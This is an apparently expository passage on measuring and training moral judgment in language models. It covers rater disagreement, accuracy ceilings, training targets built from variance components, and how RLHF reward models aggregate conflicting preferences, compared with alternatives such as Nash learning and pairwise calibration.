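Snoswell and colleagues argue that, outside extreme cases, reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, so there is no single correct answer to score against. Better recruitment can't resolve this objection. Any method of combining opinions is also partly arbitrary and can produce inconsistent results. Suppose three raters rank three acts from worst to least bad as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three think A is worse than B, two think B is worse than C, and two think C is worse than A. A model that matched all three majority labels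 would score perfectly even though its answers, taken together, were contradictory.

One proposal is to judge models as we judge one another in a society with many moral outlooks. A reasonable model would give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make understandable mistakes. This standard avoids penalizing a defensible minority answer. But someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable and which reasons are adequate, and those judges will disagree too. A project that adopts this standard would need to measure its judges' reliability as it would for any other labels.

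*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. The distinction matters for predicting how a model will behave in situations that no one has tested. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the coauthors works, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. A model could match every label in a test because it had learned which phrases usually go with "wrong", then fail on a case that uses those phrases differently.

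Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also criticize tests that only check whether a model predicts people's verdicts. Such tests usually present a short story in which the morally important facts already stand out. They argue that a competent adviser or agent would have to find those facts among many irrelevant ones.

Lourie and colleagues defend descriptive benchmarks by making a more limited claim for them. Scruples tests only whether a system can anticipate the norms of the communities where it operates, and they treat which norms developers should build into it as a separate question. Anticipating a community's norms is useful whatever the moral truth is. For example, an assistant drafting a message to a grieving colleague needs to know what the colleague would find offensive. Lourie and colleagues also warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate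 for another.

This defense is sound for the claim that a model "predicts this forum's verdicts almost as well as possible", but not for the claim that it "makes accurate moral judgments". The critics' arguments don't make prediction scores worthless. Almost everyone agrees that gratuitous cruelty is wrong, so a model that often approves of it has a serious fault. A low score on such cases is therefore strong evidence against a model, though a high score is only weak evidence that it will judge well on other cases.

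### Questions to ask about an accuracy claim

1. **Whose judgments do the labels record, and what did the raters have to answer?** Five people from one region can't stand for "human values", and predictions of what others would think differ from the raters' own views.
2. **How many people judged each scenario, and are the individual votes available?** With only a majority label, or with three votes per scenario, the ceiling for yes/no answers can remain uncertain by ten percentage points.
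3. **Does the ceiling match the claim?** A ceiling from raters who all read one wording is too high for a claim about the act in general. It should also have an interval. With 100 scenarios, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.83 to 0.92.
4. **Are the human and model scores comparable?** They should use the same statistic, answer options and target. Comparing a model with a majority, but one person with another, favors the model.
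5. **What would a simple rule score?** On the Scruples anecdotes, a baseline that ignored the stories scored 0.161. RoBERTa's 0.305 was therefore only about a quarter of the way from that baseline to the estimated ceiling of 0.707.
6. **How does the model do on contested scenarios?** If the project removed them, the claim applies only to clear cases. If it kept them, it should report scores separately by level of consensus.
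7. **Could the model have seen the answers?** Public benchmarks and forum discussions may be in its training data. New scenarios are a better check than rewritten ones, since a model may still recognize a rewritten story.
8. **What supports any claim beyond predicting opinion?** Relevant evidence would include verdicts that change when the moral facts change, consistent treatment of similar cases, and reasons that continue to predict the model's answers in new situations.

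## Choosing training targets from the variance components

A training target is the answer that developers adjust a model to give. When raters disagree, the target can be the most common answer, a summary of all the answers, or a separate answer for each person or group. Developers can also derive the target from a principle they have chosen instead of from the raters' answers.

Suppose ten raters judge whether it is wrong to tell a friend a comforting lie, and six answer "wrong" while four answer "acceptable". The split could be occasion noise, with all ten raters undecided and each answering "wrong" 60% of the time, or it could reflect stable views, with six raters who would always answer "wrong" and four who would always answer "acceptable". One round of votes isn't enough to tell these cases apart. If the same people voted again, stable views would produce another 6 to 4 vote, whereas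 noise would produce a tie 20% of the time and a majority for "acceptable" 17% of the time.

### Six targets for one vote

| Target | What the model learns to predict | Components that favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The most common answer | Small personal-view component, so most disagreement is noise |
| Severity-adjusted average | The answer of a rater of average severity | Large severity component, small personal-view component |
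| Soft label | The share of raters giving each answer | Large personal-view component, little noise |
| One prediction per rater | Each rater's own answer | Large personal-view component and many labels per rater |
| One prediction per group | Each group's typical answer | Large group-by-scenario component, small differences within groups |
| Chosen standard | The answer that follows from a written rule | None, because the reason for the rule lies outside the votes |

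If the target is the **majority label**, training minimizes the loss −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to "wrong". This loss is lowest at q = 1, so training pushes the model toward answering "wrong" with complete confidence. If the split is noise, "wrong" is still the answer every rater gives most often. But when the split is stable, four of the ten people reject the model's answer, and its output doesn't show that anyone disagrees.

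To train on a **severity-adjusted average** of yes/no answers, the developer adds a term for each rater's severity to the model's log-odds during training and drops it afterwards. Suppose the split is noise, and the raters' answers to other scenarios show that all ten are stricter than average by 0.6 on the log-odds scale. A 60% share of "unacceptable" answers corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Subtracting 0.6 gives −0.19, or 45%, so the label changes to "acceptable".

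If the split is stable, the adjustment treats the four votes accepting the lie as leniency when those raters also accept most other acts, but leaves the vote as it is when they are lenient only about lies. This target fails if raters share too few scenarios for anyone to estimate their severity. It can also remove real moral strictness along with differences in how raters use the scale.

With a **soft label**, the loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. Training one shared model on the ten votes as separate examples has the same effect, because their average loss is the same expression. If the annotators' views are stable, the model learns the right division of opinion. If the split comes from noise, the model learns that 40% of people accept the lie, although nobody has settled on that answer. Ten votes also give only a rough estimate of the 60% share, with a 95%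 interval from about 31% to 83%.

A model that predicts each rater's vote has some parameters shared by all raters and some specific to each, and its loss is summed over individual votes. If the disagreement comes from stable views, a perfect model of this kind would get all ten answers right, while a shared model could get at most six. If the disagreement is noise, there is nothing individual to learn. A model that memorized the ten votes would then match only 52% of the same raters' later answers, compared with 60% for one that always predicted "wrong".

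**One prediction per group.** The structure is the same, with groups in place of individuals. Five raters per group are far too few. Randomly dividing these ten voters into two groups of five would produce opposite majorities 52% of the time. Even with stable views and many more raters, group labels help only if the groups differ in their judgments. If both groups split 60 to 40 in favor of "wrong", both get that label, and 40% of each group disagrees with it.

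**Chosen standard.** A rule such as "a lie is acceptable if it spares feelings and affects no decision" might give the label "acceptable" however the annotators voted. The loss is the same as for a majority label, but the target is the rule's answer. A bad rule produces labels that are consistent but wrong. If the split is noise, a rule can settle a case that people find hard. If the split is stable, the rule overrides six people's settled views, and the developer owes them a reason for doing so.

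### Evidence on predicting individual raters

On the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, Ren and colleagues predicted individual labels better by giving each rater a fixed lean, and better still with a fuller model that let raters respond differently to the content. But the fuller model needed 771 numbers per rater, compared with three for the simpler one. Noise is unpredictable, so the gains are evidence that some of the disagreement is stable, even without repeat judgments.

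The fuller model improved F1 scores by 16.6 points for purity but only 5.2 for fairness, and raters agreed less about purity. A project might therefore use a shared target for some moral concerns and individual targets for others. It doesn't need a neural network to get the leans, because using each rater's label frequencies, relative to the overall frequencies, worked about as well as using learned leans.

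The fuller model did worse when the goal was one label per tweet. When Ren and colleagues averaged its predictions for all 23 raters, the result matched the aggregated human labels much less well than the output of a model trained on aggregated labels. The simpler version did about as well as that model. Ren and colleagues attribute the fuller model's drop to having it predict how raters would label tweets on topics those raters had never seen. Separate clusters of raters thus limit what a model can learn about individuals, just as they limit a G study.

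A model can also predict individuals' labels fairly well and still miss where they will disagree. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) used labels from four people who identified the values behind political and religious arguments. Some models predicted each person's labels, and the researchers inferred disagreement when those predictions differed. These models detected disagreement with an F1 score of 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing. Models trained directly to predict disagreement scored 0.65 to 0.80. The comparison favors the direct models somewhat, because the researchers balanced the training data only for them. Still, a team that wants to flag contested scenarios should train a model to predict disagreement directly.

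*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, which compared soft labels with individual predictions on four datasets, none of them about morality. The three best teams all predicted each rater's labels first and then combined those predictions into soft labels. One of them showed a language model ten of a rater's earlier labels and asked it to predict the next one (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). In the winning team's tests, such examples helped a great deal, while demographic details hardly helped.

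Success depended on the number of raters. In a dataset where the same four people labeled every item, the best system's error was 0.124, compared with 0.345 for always predicting the most frequent label. The leading systems on that dataset also used the raters' written explanations, which a project may not have for new scenarios. In an irony dataset with 506 raters, only the winner clearly beat the same baseline, with an error of 0.289 against 0.316. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new raters.

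*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a developer decides how many jury seats each kind of rater should have. The system repeatedly fills those seats with raters from the dataset, predicts each one's answer, and combines the results into a verdict.

How jury seats are divided between groups can change the verdict. Suppose the population is 60% group A and 40% group B, and 80% of A and 30% of B call the comforting lie wrong. On a jury with the same proportions, an expected 60% of jurors would vote "wrong". On a 12-person jury with four seats for A and eight for B, the expected share would be 47%. The method shows whose views the developer chose to count, but it is only as accurate as its predictions of individual jurors.

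### Removing labels that look like noise

An older approach is to delete suspicious labels and train on the rest. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) tested two versions in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, using moral labels on tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. One deleted the texts with the most divided labels, as measured by entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees. The other deleted individual labels that didn't fit the text. For each label, they calculated

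silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label and b is its average distance from texts with the closest alternative label. A tweet labeled "loyalty" that resembles tweets labeled "harm" has a small b and a large a, so its score is negative.

Deleting labels with low silhouette scores raised accuracy on all three datasets, while deleting texts that annotators disagreed on clearly helped only on the tweets. But Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the test became easier too. Comparing the results with random deletion doesn't solve this, because random deletion leaves the hard cases in the test set. The experiment shows that models score better on cleaner data, but it doesn't establish that cleaning helps them with the texts people actually write.

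Either method can remove minority views. The 6 to 4 vote has an entropy of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two answers, whether the split comes from noise or from stable views, so the first method would delete the scenario in both cases. The second method would tend to delete labels from raters who consistently see a kind of text differently from most others. One of the paper's examples of a divided tweet welcomes the arrest of six police officers, and its labels depended on whether raters supported the police. Mokhberian and colleagues recognized this risk and suggested adjusting deletions to protect labels from minority groups.

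A safer rule is to remove a label only when there is evidence of error, such as the rater contradicting it when asked again or failing a comprehension question. The project should also keep an unfiltered test set and report how many labels it removed from each rater and group.

### Testing for one shared truth or several

Chew and colleagues propose using variance components to decide whether labels record one shared truth, with errors, or a separate truth for each annotator. If items account for most of the variance, some items are hard for everyone, which fits a shared truth, and they recommend clearer items and consensus labels. If most of the variance comes from annotators and from which pairs of annotators accept each other's labels, individual truths fit better, and they recommend label distributions or models of individual annotators.

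They fitted three logistic models to the dataset described earlier, in which four annotators judged pairs of sentences. In the first model, an error was a label that differed from the consensus. In the second, it was a label that the annotator later rejected after reviewing it alongside its explanation. The third model predicted whether a judge, meaning a person reviewing any annotator's label, would accept that label. The table gives standard deviations on the latent scale.

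| Source | Departing from the consensus | Rejecting one's own label | Accepting any annotator's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Labeler | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Trial | 0.22 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Judge | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.08 |
| Labeler–judge pair | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.48 |

Items mattered most when the consensus defined the truth, but annotators did when each person's own judgment was the standard. Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those items. Ambiguity was measured from the annotations themselves, which partly explains the higher odds. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better than a consensus does.

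The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A labeler component of 1.19 in the second model means some people rejected their own labels much more often than others rejected theirs. They may have been more self-critical, or more careless the first time, without holding different views. In the third model, the large judge component means some people accepted more labels than others, which is a difference in severity. The pair component is the best evidence of shared outlooks, but its variance is only about a quarter of the item variance (0.23 against 0.94), and all of these estimates come from four people.

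Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training, so the test can provide evidence of several truths but cannot prove them. They applied it only to this language task. Using it on moral labels would require many more raters, who would judge one another's verdicts and reasons and then repeat those judgments later. Even then, the results would show how raters' judgments are organized, not whether moral truth itself varies from person to person.

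### Hidden criteria in preference data

Developers often train chatbots on choices between responses instead of labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to score responses from these choices, and the chatbot learns to produce responses with high scores. The reward model usually assumes that

probability of preferring a to b = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

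This is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response one score, so it has no place for raters who apply different criteria.

Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend a comforting lie. Response A recommends the lie, B recommends telling the truth gently, and C recommends telling it bluntly. Six raters judge by kindness and rank the responses A, B, C. Four judge by honesty and rank them B, C, A. If each pair is compared equally often, the results are:

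| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward model ranks responses by the last column, which is the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Dropping C from the comparisons would put A first, so including C changes which response the chatbot learns to give, even though nobody ranks C highest.

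Whether B is the wrong choice depends on how strongly people feel. The table gives two sets of utilities, which measure how good each response is for a rater on a scale from 0 to 1. Both sets produce the same choices.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: six raters, four raters | 1.0, 0 | 0.9, 1.0 | 0, 0.5 |
| First case: average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Second case: six raters, four raters | 1.0, 0 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0, 0.2 |
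| Second case: average | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

B is best on average in the first case and much worse than A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Occasion noise is less of a problem, because the Borda ranking normally matches the average-utility ranking if the noise has the same distribution for every response. The serious errors come from stable disagreements between raters about particular responses, which are the equivalent of the rater-by-scenario component.

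Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model estimate a distribution of scores for each response. The share of variance between responses, r², then indicates how much the hidden criteria matter, with lower values suggesting that they matter more. In one dataset, r² was 0.89 for choices about helpfulness, 0.77 for choices about harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two combined. Like low agreement, a low r² could come from either noise or lasting differences. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that the method mainly detects hidden criteria and doesn't adapt a chatbot to new users.

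Later remedies change how training combines the choices:

- **Nash learning** looks for a response, or a random mix of responses, that no alternative would beat in a vote. In the example, it would choose A. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared the average utility each method achieves with the best possible average. When people's choices follow their preferences closely, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's, and no method can guarantee more than Nash learning if each person makes only one comparison. A guarantee about the worst case doesn't make it better every time. In the first case above, A gives people an average of 0.60 when B would give 0.94.
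- **The sign estimator**, from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) in *The Sign Estimator*, trains the reward model only to predict which response wins, not by how much. It recovers the order of average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric. In a simulation, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But moral disagreement can be lopsided. The paper's example of RLHF's failure has 70% of people mildly favoring one option and 30% strongly opposing it. About 51% of comparisons would still favor that option, so the sign estimator would choose it too.
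- **Pairwise calibration** trains several reward models so that the share preferring each response matches the share of raters who do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, and it needs no rater identities. The price is that nobody can tell whether the reward models correspond to real people's outlooks. If every pair among three responses splits evenly, half the raters may rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, or everyone may be choosing at random.
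- **Groupwise learning** trains one chatbot that responds to a user's group memberships, even when groups overlap. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off group, the best single policy would have provided 28% more utility than Nash learning did, but only 8% more than groupwise learning did. The guarantee is strongest when group members share a favorite. Since demographics explain little moral disagreement, groups defined by age or gender might gain much less.

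These remedies depend on what the developer records. A developer who keeps rater codes and repeats some comparisons can check whether a second reward model represents a lasting outlook or only noise.

### Whose views should count

Every training target involves a decision about whose views should count. Developers can't make that decision from variance components alone, because these only show where people differ. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that any method of learning from preferences amounts to a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

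Training on the majority answer gives every rater one vote, and no other single answer would match more of them. It suits decisions that need a single answer. However, the people a model affects didn't choose the raters, and recruiting different raters can change the result. Even perfectly representative raters wouldn't protect a permanent minority, which could lose every vote on the subjects it cares about most.

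Majority preferences also don't reflect how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need the money. Giving more weight to strong preferences would fix the problem in this example, but they point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It would, for instance, give more influence to people who are furious about other people's private lives.

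Supporters of plural targets hold that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, and that models hide this disagreement when they answer almost unanimously on dilemmas that divide people. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that accounting for diversity during training isn't enough if the result still reduces several acceptable answers to one. Halpern and colleagues describe three alternatives: showing a range of answers, matching the answer to the user's stated outlook, or choosing an answer at random with probability proportional to its support.

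Each alternative has drawbacks. Halpern and colleagues warn that matching answers to users can create echo chambers. Random choice is fine for story ideas but hard to defend for kidney allocation, where two identical patients could get different decisions by luck. Showing a range of views means deciding which ones to include. Halpern and colleagues prove that their method can, with limited loss of accuracy, leave out views that disagree unusually often with the population. But an unusual view isn't necessarily a bad one. Early opponents of slavery, for example, would have been outliers in many societies.

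The main argument for principles is that most people can be wrong, and counting their votes more carefully won't correct the mistake. A written principle can also protect people whom raters overlook, and it gives critics something definite to challenge. In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticize and revise its own responses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses this method alongside RLHF.

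Critics can reply that using principles transfers power from many raters to a few developers. Principles also conflict, and words such as "harm" need interpretation, so people still disagree when they apply them. Developers can at least measure that disagreement by asking raters to apply the principles and estimating the variance components again. The objection about power is harder to answer, because even if developers published the principles and let affected people contest them, which would help, they would still decide which objections to accept.

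The strength of these arguments depends on what the model is used for. A content filter has to keep or remove each post, so it needs one answer. People whose posts are removed also deserve a stated reason, which favors a published standard over an unexplained majority. A model that gives advice can describe the disagreement about comforting lies, if repeat judgments show that the disagreement is stable, without treating gratuitous cruelty as an open question.
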